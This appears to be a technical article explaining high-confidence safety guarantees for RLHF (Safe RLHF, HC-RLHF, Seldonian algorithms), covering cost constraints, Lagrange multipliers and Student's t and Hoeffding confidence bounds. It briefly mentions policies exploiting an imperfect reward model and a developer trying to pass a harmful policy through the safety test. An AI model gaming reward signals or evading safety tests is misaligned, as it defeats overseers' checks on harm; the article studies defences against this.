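# High-probability safety guarantees for training language models under a cost constraint

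## How language models are trained under a limit on harm

A training procedure with a high-probability safety guarantee makes a language model as helpful as it can while keeping the model's average harmfulness, as scored by a separate network, below a limit the user sets. The guarantee is that the probability of returning a model that is really over the limit is no higher than a small number the user also picks, such as 5 per cent. The approach combines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting language models to what people want, with statistical methods from a family of learning algorithms that test their own results before releasing them. A version of RLHF with an explicit limit on harm has existed since 2023.

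### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF begins with a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Such a model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on prompts paired with good responses written by people or other language models, which raises the probability it assigns to those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Developers keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned policy, called the reference model π_ref, for the third stage.

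Writing a good response takes time, and choosing the better of two is much quicker. So in the second stage annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, r(x, y), a network that takes a prompt and a response and puts out a single number for how good the response is. Getting from choices to numbers requires some assumption about how the one produces the other, and most work in the field uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

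P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂) are their scores, and P is the probability that an annotator prefers the first. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. P depends only on the gap between the scores. If the gap is 0, the annotator is equally likely to pick either response; a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent.

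Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). A pair ranked correctly with a gap of 3 adds about 0.05 to the loss, and the same pair ranked the wrong way round adds about 3.05, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) calls the Bradley–Terry model a standard assumption. The assumption fails when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no single score can reproduce those preferences.

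In the third stage the reward model takes the annotators' place. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often one called proximal policy optimisation, PPO) shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. Left to itself this tends to go wrong. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy under enough pressure finds text that scores highly and reads badly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

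maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the true average over prompts from some distribution and the policy's responses to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses, and β is its weight. If training makes a response four times as probable as it was under the reference model, the log ratio is log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, this subtracts about 0.14 from that response's reward.

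This objective has an exact solution. As Du and colleagues explain, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Raising a response's reward by β multiplies its probability, relative to the others, by about 2.7. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to where it started, and the less the reward affects it. Nobody can compute this solution directly for a real language model because it requires a sum over every possible response, so reinforcement learning has to approximate it.

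### The trouble with a single score

So far, one number has represented everything people might want from a response. That works badly when they want things that conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the conflict with two responses to the question of how to become a serial killer. The more helpful response gives a full, well-organized answer, while the less harmful one refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator who can give only one verdict has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the resulting data don't record how they did so.

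Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge responses from their first round of training in two ways, once with an overall preference and once with separate rankings for helpfulness and safety. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65 per cent of the time on the overall preference, and modestly more often on helpfulness (69.00 per cent) and safety (66.53 per cent). The difference was larger in the researchers' quality checks, where the approval rate was at least 90 per cent for separate rankings but below 80 per cent for overall preferences. A model trained on the overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with separate scores.

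An obvious fix is to fit separate scores for reward and harm, then train on the reward minus ν times the harm, where ν is a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven values of ν, from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as their proposed method. This evidence is not conclusive, since it comes from one set of experiments by the method's own inventors, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a 2025 paper, returned to a fixed penalty. A more basic problem is that the weight is hard to choose, because nobody can say beforehand how much harm a model will do at, for example, ν = 2. A user can more easily say how much harm is acceptable and let the training find the weight.

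### Reward, cost and a limit

Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, trains a language model under a limit on harm. Annotators first check each response against 14 categories of harm and label it safe or unsafe. They then rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Safe RLHF trains a standard reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, c(x, y), on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model uses the same Bradley–Terry formula with "more harmful" in place of "better", so a higher cost means a more harmful response. Safe RLHF also adds terms to this model's loss that use the safe and unsafe labels.

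Ideally the limit would hold for every response: c(x, y) ≤ 0, whatever the prompt and whatever the policy happens to say. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way of ensuring that. A language model gives some probability to an enormous number of responses, and the condition would have to hold for each of them. Dai and colleagues therefore replaced it with a condition on the average, and nearly all the later work has followed them. In the notation that has since become common, the problem is:

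maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

The second part is the cost constraint, where the threshold τ is the highest average cost the user accepts. Limiting the average cost instead of the cost of every response is a large concession, since a policy can offset a harmful response with several very mild ones.

In the original experiments, the threshold was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. Training started from Alpaca-7B, a small model even by 2023 standards. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after the third round. The constraint was not solely responsible for that drop, because before the second and third rounds the researchers also attacked the model with prompts of their own and added the successful ones to the training set. *Robust General Utility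 for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the original formulation in its own experiments, calling it "the standard constrained RLHF objective".

### How a multiplier enforces the limit

Gradient-based training needs something to maximise, and a constraint is not that. The standard device for turning one into the other is a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as a price on each unit of cost. The constrained problem becomes

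L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (E[c(x, y)] − τ)

and training alternates between two kinds of step. One changes the policy so as to raise L, with the price held where it is. The other changes the price so as to lower L, with the policy held where it is. When the average cost is above τ, the bracket is positive and a higher λ lowers L, so the price goes up and the next policy update gives more weight to avoiding harm. When the average cost is below τ there is slack, the bracket is negative, and the price comes down. The policy can then spend the slack on being more helpful.

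The particular rule in Safe RLHF works on the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps λ from ever becoming negative:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (average cost − τ)

In the first round, λ started at 1 and the learning rate α was 0.01. An average cost 2 points above the threshold would move λ from 1 to about 1.02, and an average 2 points below it would move λ to about 0.98. Training repeats these small adjustments many times.

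*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied the multiplier λ by itself, for a method (LARA) that leaves the language model unchanged and uses λ only to choose among its responses. The paper proved that if the policy is the best possible one for each λ, its average cost never rises as λ rises. It also showed that the right λ, whenever it is above zero, is the one at which the average cost equals the limit τ exactly. Economists would call this value a shadow price. In a test with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the calibrated value was 0.6. At lower values the average cost exceeded the limit, while higher values kept it within the limit but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

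If harm and helpfulness conflict, a successful optimiser brings the policy right up to the harm limit, because staying below it would give up some helpfulness. The policy may well exceed the limit on the way there. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that methods of this kind can temporarily break the constraint while the multiplier adapts. In their experiments, the standard method crossed the limit repeatedly. Their own method stayed within it throughout but ended further from the best attainable reward.

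### The sample average and the true average

Another difficulty would remain even with a better optimiser. The constraint applies to E[c(x, y)], the true average cost over all the prompts that might arrive and all the responses the policy might give. Nobody can calculate this average. Training uses only a finite set of prompts, one or two responses to each, and the cost model's scores for those responses. Dai and colleagues kept a moving average of recent scores and used it in the update rule as if it were the true average.

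A small example shows how far the sample average can be from the true average. Suppose the limit is 0 and a trained policy produces only two kinds of response: four in five have a cost of −2, and one in five has a cost of 9. The true average is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 9 = 0.2, so the policy is over the limit. Now suppose we take ten prompts at random and score one response to each. If two of the ten responses have a cost of 9, the sample average is 0.2, the same as the true average. If only one does, the sample average is (9 × (−2) + 9) / 10 = −0.9, and the policy appears to be well inside the limit. A sample of ten contains at most one response with a cost of 9 about 38 per cent of the time. With a thousand prompts, the chance of a sample average below 0 is still about 7 per cent.

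This kind of training aims for policies close to the limit, and when a policy's true average is exactly τ, the average of a reasonably large sample will fall below τ about half the time. A true average of 0.2 is a minor violation when the limit is 0, and a policy far above the limit would be much easier to catch. But Safe RLHF gives a user who sees an acceptable average at the end of training no bound on the chance that the true average is too high.

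Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) proposed HC-RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. The method is meant to keep the chance of returning a policy over the cost threshold at or below a failure probability δ that the user chooses. It trains the policy against a deliberately strict version of the cost constraint, then applies a safety test on prompts held back from training. If the policy passes, the method returns it to the user. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

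### Where later work places HC-RLHF

Papers from 2026 treat HC-RLHF as one of several ways to strengthen Safe RLHF, but they differ on which part needs strengthening. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe RLHF as limiting expected cost and HC-RLHF as limiting it with high confidence. It proposes RAD, which instead compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model. The LARA paper lists HC-RLHF and RAD alongside SafeDPO, which seeks the same constrained optimum through supervised learning, without a reinforcement learning stage. Unlike LARA, all three change the model's weights. HC-RLHF, RAD and LARA share a first author, Yaswanth Chittepu, so this view of the field is partly one research group's description of its own work.

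Methods differ in which models their guarantees cover. HC-RLHF is a Seldonian algorithm, meaning it is designed so that the chance of returning a solution that breaks a user's constraint is at most δ. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) observes that such an algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained. Its own method takes an existing model, possibly an unsafe one, and controls the expected risk by rejecting some of its outputs. Chen and colleagues are stricter in another respect. They want a high-probability guarantee for every policy that runs during training, including the slightly altered copies their algorithm tries out to gather feedback, because people may inspect or even deploy a policy before training has finished. HC-RLHF does not provide a guarantee for those intermediate policies.

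## What the guarantee promises and what it does not

HC-RLHF comes with one formal promise, which Chittepu and colleagues write as a single inequality:

Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a random set of prompts from the same source as the ones users will send. The symbol alg stands for the whole procedure, safety test included, and its output, alg(D), is either a policy or the answer No Solution Found. For a policy π, the function g is the true average cost minus the threshold:

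g(π) = E[c(x, y)] − τ

g is positive exactly when the policy violates the cost constraint. With τ = 0 and δ = 0.05, the procedure has at most a 5 per cent chance of returning a policy whose true average cost is above 0.

A promise of a 0 per cent chance of failure would be useless, because no finite sample of prompts can prove that the average cost over all prompts is within the limit. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an overview of the research behind this kind of guarantee, points out that an algorithm that needed certainty could never act.

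D is the only source of randomness in the inequality. If 1,000 laboratories each collected their own prompts from the same source and ran the same procedure with the same cost model, τ and δ, some would draw milder test prompts than usual and pass a policy that is over the limit. With δ at 0.05, we should expect at most about 50 laboratories to end up with such a policy. δ limits how often the procedure makes this error across repeated runs, but no laboratory can tell from its own run whether the error has occurred.

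The guarantee does not cover errors in the cost model. The human comparisons used to train the cost model are not part of D, so all 1,000 laboratories share whatever errors it has. The inequality also doesn't include reward, so a policy that refuses every question could satisfy it.

### The Seldonian framework

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) proposed the inequality as a requirement for machine learning algorithms in general, eight years before HC-RLHF. A fuller version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), appeared in *Science*. Philip Thomas, the first author of both, is also an author of HC-RLHF. The name "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who deals in probabilities, whereas Asimov's robots follow absolute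 laws.

The usual way to design a learning algorithm is to write down an objective and look for the solution that maximises it, such as a regression line or a set of network weights. In the Seldonian framework the designer looks for an algorithm instead:

maximise f(a) over algorithms a, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i

The function f scores how useful an algorithm is. Each gᵢ measures one kind of undesirable behaviour and has its own failure probability δᵢ. HC-RLHF has only one constraint. With several constraints, the chance that at least one fails can be as large as the sum of the δᵢ. Finding the best algorithm is usually intractable, so Thomas and colleagues treat the constraints as mandatory and ask designers only to do as well as they can on f.

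The guarantee is meant to shift the work of preventing undesirable behaviour from an algorithm's user to its designer. Thomas and colleagues show how hard that work is for a user with a synthetic hiring problem, in which an algorithm predicts applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. The applicants come from two groups of equal size, the data contain no recording bias, and the best possible predictor is a straight line, which is what the algorithm fits. Ordinary least squares regression still favours one group. The gap between the two groups' average prediction errors is 0.67, on a scale where aptitudes mostly run from −3 to 3, and it would remain with infinite data. It arises because minimising squared error makes predictions too high for people with low aptitude and too low for people with high aptitude, and one group has more people with low aptitude. An employer who is not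 a statistician is unlikely to work that out. With a Seldonian algorithm, the employer only has to specify the largest acceptable gap and a δ, because the designer has already built the algorithm to respect them.

HC-RLHF gives users less control than the original framework, which lets them define g themselves, for instance by typing an equation or labelling past outcomes as undesirable. In HC-RLHF, the annotators' rankings and the cost model determine what counts as harm, and the user chooses τ and δ. The units are also harder to interpret. Most people can judge whether a gap of 0.05 grade points matters, but an average cost of −4 means little to anyone who doesn't know the cost model.

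HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian under the 2019 definition by Thomas and colleagues. They apply that term to algorithms that rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as treating a sample average as exactly normally distributed. They warn designers not to drop the "quasi" by simply listing such an assumption as a condition of use. HC-RLHF uses Student's t-test in its safety test, and its theorem assumes a normally distributed sample mean, so the chance of failure is at most *roughly* δ. Chittepu and colleagues note that a different bound, which needs bounded costs instead of normality, could replace the t-test.

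### Predicting grades and dosing insulin

The first demonstration in the *Science* paper used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their grade averages over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exam scores. Thomas and colleagues defined undesirable behaviour as a large difference between the average prediction errors for men and for women. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. UMass Amherst puts the gap at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. With a permitted gap of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, two versions of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm stayed within the limit, and neither ever returned No Solution Found.

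The guarantee is about repeated draws of data, so one good result on one dataset is weak evidence for it. A companion experiment on the same records came closer to testing it. The algorithms had to predict whether a student's average would be above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness, and the researchers ran 250 trials with varying amounts of data. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition.

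The other demonstration concerned type 1 diabetes. People with the disease inject insulin before meals, using a formula called a bolus calculator to work out the dose. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal. The Seldonian algorithm was used to improve an existing calculator for a simulated patient, under the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent. A standard algorithm whose objective included a penalty for low blood sugar often returned calculators that made it more prevalent. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

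No failures in 200 trials is a strong result, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Some of the success came from the algorithm keeping the existing calculator when data were scarce. Thomas and colleagues presented both demonstrations as proofs of principle and did not intend either insulin algorithm for direct clinical use.

### What δ does not measure

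δ is not the share of harmful responses. Suppose nine in ten of a policy's responses have a cost of −2 and one in ten has a cost of 8. The average is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 8 = −1. If τ is 0, this policy meets the constraint, whether the user set δ to 0.1 or to 0.0001, and yet a tenth of its responses have a cost well above 0. The 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues is careful to separate the probability that a solution causes undesirable behaviour from the probability that an algorithm returns a solution of that kind. UMass Amherst's overview is looser. It describes δ as a cap on the probability that Seldonian algorithms "produce undesirable behavior", which a reader could easily apply to single responses.

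A user who cares about the share of bad outcomes can define g to limit it. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier, where g is at or below zero only if the probability of calling a malignant tumour benign is at most 0.1 per cent. For a language model, g could be the share of responses that are harmful (cost above 0), minus 0.01. The value δ would then limit the probability that the procedure returns a policy that gives harmful responses more than 1 per cent of the time.

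Once training is over, the policy's true average cost is fixed, and it is either above τ or not, though nobody knows which. δ is therefore not the probability that the trained model is unsafe. For the same reason, Thomas and colleagues say that the probability of a particular solution being safe can only be 0 or 1.

A user may still want to know how confident to be in this particular model. That requires a prior, an estimate made before the test of how likely this kind of training is to produce a safe policy. Thomas and colleagues considered algorithms that require enough belief, based on the data, that a solution is safe, but rejected them, partly because an algorithm choosing among many solutions could then return an unsafe one with a probability far above δ. Their objection applies to particular measures of belief, such as likelihoods. A full Bayesian calculation with a correct prior would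 avoid this problem, but there is no agreed prior for trained language models. The Seldonian guarantee doesn't use a prior, so it cannot give the probability that a particular model is safe.

δ bounds the probability that the procedure returns an unsafe model. The most important mistake in practice is to read it as the probability that a model is unsafe *given that the procedure returned it*. Suppose δ = 0.1 and we run the whole procedure 1,000 times, with fresh prompts each time. In 900 runs, the candidate ends up just over the limit, and the safety test passes about one in ten of these, the most δ allows. The other 100 candidates are just within the limit, and half of them pass. About 90 of the roughly 140 returned models are therefore unsafe, or 64%.

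| Candidate | Runs | Passes the test | No Solution Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over the limit | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Within the limit | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 860 |

The procedure returns an unsafe model in 90 of 1,000 runs, or 9 per cent, so it meets its guarantee. But it returns a model in only 140 of those runs, so 64 per cent of the models it returns are unsafe. A model that a user receives therefore has about a 36 per cent chance of being safe, not 90 per cent.

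The same thing happens in screening for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false alarms even if the test is fairly accurate. In general:

P(unsafe | returned) = P(unsafe and returned) / P(returned) ≤ δ / P(returned)

The guarantee limits the probability that the procedure returns an unsafe model, but not how often it returns a model at all. If it returns a model in 95 per cent of runs, the chance that a returned model is unsafe is at most 0.1 / 0.95, or about 10.5 per cent, so misreading the guarantee as a 10 per cent limit on that chance does little harm. At the 14 per cent return rate in the table, the bound is 71 per cent. Most users cannot work out their return rate, because estimating it means repeating the whole procedure on fresh data, and they will train a large model only once.

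Better training can reduce the share of returned models that are unsafe, even if the test stays the same. Suppose 900 candidates are within the limit and 100 are just over it, with the same pass rates as before. Then 450 safe models and 10 unsafe ones pass, so only about 2 per cent of the returned models are unsafe. Constraint tightening is useful partly because it makes safe candidates more common.

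Chittepu and colleagues state the guarantee correctly in their theorem, but they are less careful elsewhere. They write that if the upper confidence bound is low enough, "the candidate model is likely to behave safely once deployed". In the table, however, a candidate that passes is more likely than not to be over the limit. The table is close to a worst case, though. A candidate far above the limit would pass much less often than one time in ten, so the unsafe models that pass tend to exceed the limit only slightly.

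### No Solution Found

An algorithm may return No Solution Found because the limit is too strict for any useful policy to meet, because the requirements contradict one another (as several common definitions of fairness do), or because there is too little data for the confidence the user wants. In the synthetic hiring problem, with δ = 0.05 and a permitted gap of 0.1, a strictly Seldonian algorithm needed data on around 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while a quasi-Seldonian version needed about 10,000.

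So this answer means only that the test prompts did not establish that the candidate was within the limit. A rejected candidate can still be safe, as 50 of the 860 in the table above were.

The inequality requires a value of g for every possible output, but No Solution Found is not a policy and so has no average cost. Chittepu and colleagues assign it g = 0, which counts as safe. Thomas and colleagues also treated it as safe in 2019, requiring only that g be at or below 0. Their 2017 preprint instead has g above 0, which would count every such answer as a failure. That looks like a mistake, because the same page says that an algorithm that always returns No Solution Found is Seldonian, which is true only if the answer counts as safe.

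An algorithm that ignores its data and never returns a model can never return an unsafe one, so it satisfies the guarantee for every δ, including 0. Thomas and colleagues call it "trivially Seldonian" and rely on the objective f to rule it out, since an algorithm that never produces anything should score badly for usefulness. We can therefore learn very little about how good a procedure is from its guarantee alone. We also need to know how often it returns a model and how helpful those models are.

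Counting No Solution Found as safe is harmless if the user then deploys nothing. But often a model is already in use, and the natural response is to keep it. Chittepu and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, who may go back to a base model. Thomas and colleagues also recommend falling back on the existing system, but concede that the framework may not suit applications that require a new decision.

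In the insulin experiment, falling back on the existing calculator is safe by construction, because the constraint is that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent than it is under that calculator. HC-RLHF instead uses a fixed threshold, τ, and an old model's average cost can be well above it. Counting No Solution Found as safe therefore assumes that whatever the user does next keeps the average cost at or below τ. That is often doubtful, because people tend to start safety training when their current model is not safe enough, as Dai and colleagues did with Alpaca-7B.

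If the old model is over the limit and every user who gets No Solution Found goes back to it, the counts in the table mean that 860 users are running an unsafe old model and 90 are running an unsafe new one. In total, 950 of the 1,000 users are running an unsafe model, although the formal failure rate is still 9 per cent.

One remedy is to safety-test the old model as well, although the user then has to divide δ between the two tests. Another is to copy the insulin experiment and define g as the new model's average cost minus the old model's. The old model then has g = 0 by definition, so falling back on it cannot break the constraint. The drawback is that the guarantee becomes relative. The new model will probably be no more harmful on average than the old one, however harmful the old one was.

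## Upper confidence bounds and the safety test

The safety test, which runs after training, provides HC-RLHF's guarantee. Nobody can calculate the candidate's true average cost, so the test uses a sample to compute an upper confidence bound, U, which is at least the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. The procedure returns the candidate only if U is at or below the threshold τ.

### Running the test

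The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Split the prompts at random into a training part and a test part. Chittepu and colleagues kept 4,000 prompts for the test.
2. Train the candidate on the training part only, then freeze it.
3. Sample one response from the frozen candidate for each test prompt.
4. Score each response with the cost model. This gives m costs, Z₁ to Z_m, one for each test prompt.
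5. Compute U from these costs and δ.
6. If U ≤ τ, return the candidate. Otherwise, return No Solution Found.

The test prompts must play no part in training. A policy usually does better on prompts it has trained on than on new ones, so if it trained on the test prompts, its average cost on them would be misleadingly low. Indirect uses of the test prompts cause the same problem, such as checking a half-trained policy on them and then changing the learning rate.

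The responses must also be new, generated by the policy being tested, because scoring responses from an existing dataset would measure whichever policy produced them. Algorithm 1, the pseudocode for HC-RLHF, loops over pairs of prompts and responses "in" the test set, but the set contains only prompts.

Sampling extra responses to the same prompts helps less than sampling responses to new prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to have similar costs. Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 5, and half of the variance comes from differences between prompts. With one response to each of 4,000 prompts, a user would add about 0.10 to the sample average to get U (using Student's t and δ = 0.1). With two responses per prompt, the correct method is to average the two costs for each prompt and treat the result as one observation, which reduces the amount added to about 0.09. A user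 who treated all 8,000 costs as independent would add only about 0.07, which is too little.

### Why the guarantee holds

Once training has finished, the candidate is a fixed policy with true average cost μ. The test prompts are still random and had no influence on training, so the candidate's costs on them are independent draws with average μ. Upper confidence bounds are designed for such draws, so U falls below μ with probability at most δ.

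If μ ≤ τ, the candidate is safe, and the procedure cannot break its promise whichever answer it gives. If μ > τ, the procedure fails only by returning the candidate, which it does only when U ≤ τ. In that case U ≤ τ < μ, so the bound must have fallen below the true average:

Pr(μ > τ and the procedure returns the candidate) ≤ Pr(U < μ) ≤ δ

This holds for every candidate that training could produce, so it still holds when we account for the randomness of the training prompts. Returning No Solution Found counts as safe, so it adds nothing to the probability of failure.

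This argument does not depend on how the candidate was trained. It would apply to a candidate from ordinary RLHF, or to one from a developer who wanted to get a harmful policy past the test, as long as the developer had no access to the test prompts. HC-RLHF's stricter training limit makes candidates more likely to pass, but the guarantee would hold without it.

Chittepu and colleagues prove their theorem in much the same way, but they overstate the result in one line near the end, where they conclude that Pr(g(θ_c) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for the candidate θ_c. With δ = 0.1, this would mean that at least 90 per cent of all candidates are safe, including those that fail the test. A test after training cannot make candidates safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 900 candidates were over the limit, and the guarantee still held because the test rejected 810 of them. The theorem is about the output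 of the whole procedure, alg(D), and the earlier steps of the proof establish it.

### Subtracting the threshold

Algorithm 1 has a more important discrepancy. Chittepu and colleagues define g as the true average cost minus τ, but the safety test in their pseudocode computes U from the raw costs and returns the candidate if U ≤ 0. Their proof also treats each raw cost as an unbiased estimate of g, which is correct only if τ = 0.

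Suppose the user sets τ = −4 and the candidate has a true average cost of −2, which is over the limit. With 4,000 test prompts, U would be about −1.9. Since this is below 0, the test as written would return the candidate almost every time, and the probability of failure would be close to 100 per cent instead of 10 per cent. If τ is positive, the guarantee still holds, but the test rejects many candidates that should pass, those with an average cost between 0 and τ.

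The remedy is to compare U with τ, as in the six steps above, or to subtract τ from each cost and compare the resulting bound with 0. These are equivalent because subtracting a constant shifts the sample average without changing the spread of the costs. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the direct comparison for a related problem, deciding whether a fast language model, a slower one or a human should label each item in a dataset. It accepts a decision rule only if the upper confidence bound on the rule's error rate is at or below the user's tolerance.

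Chittepu and colleagues estimated how often HC-RLHF fails only at τ = 0, where the discrepancy makes no difference. They also trained models at thresholds down to −12, but judged the safety of those models on separate data, using the definition of g that subtracts τ. Anyone who implements the method or runs the public code with a nonzero threshold should first check the comparison in the safety test. The pseudocode is from the June 2025 preprint. RLJ (2025) lists the published paper under a slightly different title, ending in "High-Confidence Safety Guarantees".

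### Student's t and Hoeffding's inequality

The proof works with any valid upper confidence bound. A common choice is the sample average plus a test margin. A smaller margin lets more safe candidates pass, but it usually requires stronger assumptions. Chittepu and colleagues use a bound based on Student's t-test and offer one based on Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. Thomas and colleagues had already used both in the first Seldonian algorithms.

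The Student's t bound is

U = Z̄ + t(1 − δ, m − 1) · s / √m

Here Z̄ is the sample average of the m costs, and s is their sample standard deviation:

s = √[ ((Z₁ − Z̄)² + … + (Z_m − Z̄)²) / (m − 1) ]

Dividing s by √m estimates how far a sample average typically lands from the true average. A variable that follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom falls below the multiplier t(1 − δ, m − 1) with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.38 with 10 prompts and 1.28 with 4,000. It is larger for small samples because s is a less reliable estimate there. The bound is exact if the individual costs are normally distributed. Otherwise it relies on the central limit theorem, which makes the average of a large sample approximately normal.

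The policy in the first section's example was slightly over a limit of 0 but looked safe when a sample of ten responses averaged −0.9. The Student's t bound with δ = 0.1 adds a test margin of about 1.5 to that average, so U is about 0.6 and the policy fails the test. With 1,000 prompts, U is below 0 less than half a per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for the sample average.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, gives

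U = Z̄ + (b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

Here a and b are the lowest and highest costs that can occur, and ln is the natural logarithm. The bound holds for every sample size and every distribution of costs between a and b, without a normal approximation. It doesn't use s, so the margin is the same whether the costs are tightly bunched or spread across the whole range.

To compare the two bounds, suppose that m = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, the values in HC-RLHF's experiments, and that costs have a standard deviation of 5 and a range of 40. These last two numbers are assumptions for illustration. The margins are then

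Student's t: 1.28 × 5 / √4,000 ≈ 0.10

Hoeffding: 40 × √(2.30 / 8,000) ≈ 0.68

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two responses to the same prompt differ in cost by 0.10, an annotator would pick the higher-cost one as more harmful about 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. With a difference of 0.68, it would be about 66 per cent. A policy that has to stay 0.68 below the limit will probably lose noticeably more helpfulness than one that has to stay 0.10 below it.

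Hoeffding's margin is 6.7 times as large, mainly because it is based on the largest possible standard deviation. Costs between a and b reach that maximum when half of them are at each end. With a range of 40, the maximum is 20, four times the assumed value of 5. The rest of the gap comes from the multiplier. Hoeffding's margin can be written as 2.15 × 20 / √m, and 2.15 is about 1.7 times the 1.28 in the Student's t bound.

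Both margins shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving a margin takes four times as many prompts. If a candidate's sample average is 0.1 below the threshold, certifying it takes about 4,100 prompts with the Student's t bound and about 184,000 with Hoeffding's. The larger number is more than twice the 72,000 training samples that Chittepu and colleagues used in one of their experiments. Test prompts don't need human labels, since the cost model does the scoring, but they have to come from the same source as the prompts users will send.

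A smaller δ increases the margin comparatively little. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the Student's t margin from 0.10 to 0.18 and Hoeffding's from 0.68 to 0.96.

The margin also determines how often safe candidates fail. With the Student's t bound and the same assumptions, the chance of passing depends on the candidate's true average cost as follows:

| True average cost | Chance of passing |
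|---|---|
| 0.2 above τ | 0.007% |
| 0.1 above τ | 0.5% |
| Barely above τ | 10% |
| 0.1 below τ | 49% |
| 0.2 below τ | 89% |
| 0.3 below τ | 99% |

The failure probability gets close to δ only for candidates just over the limit. With Hoeffding's bound, even a candidate 0.3 below τ would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing, and a candidate would need to be about 0.68 below τ to pass half the time.

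Another practical difficulty with Hoeffding's bound is that a cost model's output usually has no built-in minimum or maximum, so the user has to clip the costs to a range [a, b]. Raising costs below a to a is harmless, because it can only increase the average and make the test stricter, but lowering costs above b to b is risky, because the test then applies to an average that leaves out part of the cost of the worst responses.

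### Using the spread without assuming normality

Statisticians have developed bounds that use the observed spread of the data, as the Student's t bound does, but hold without a normal approximation. One of these is the empirical Bernstein bound, which Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in its best-known form in 2009:

U = Z̄ + s · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / m ) + 7 (b − a) ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

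The first term added to Z̄ resembles the Student's t margin, with a multiplier of about 2.4 instead of 1.28 at δ = 0.1. The last term accounts for rare, extreme costs that the sample may have missed. It depends on the whole range, but it shrinks as 1/m instead of 1/√m, so it matters less as the sample grows. The formula has 2/δ where Hoeffding's has 1/δ because the bound can fail if the sample average is too low or if the sample shows too little spread, and half of δ is assigned to each possibility.

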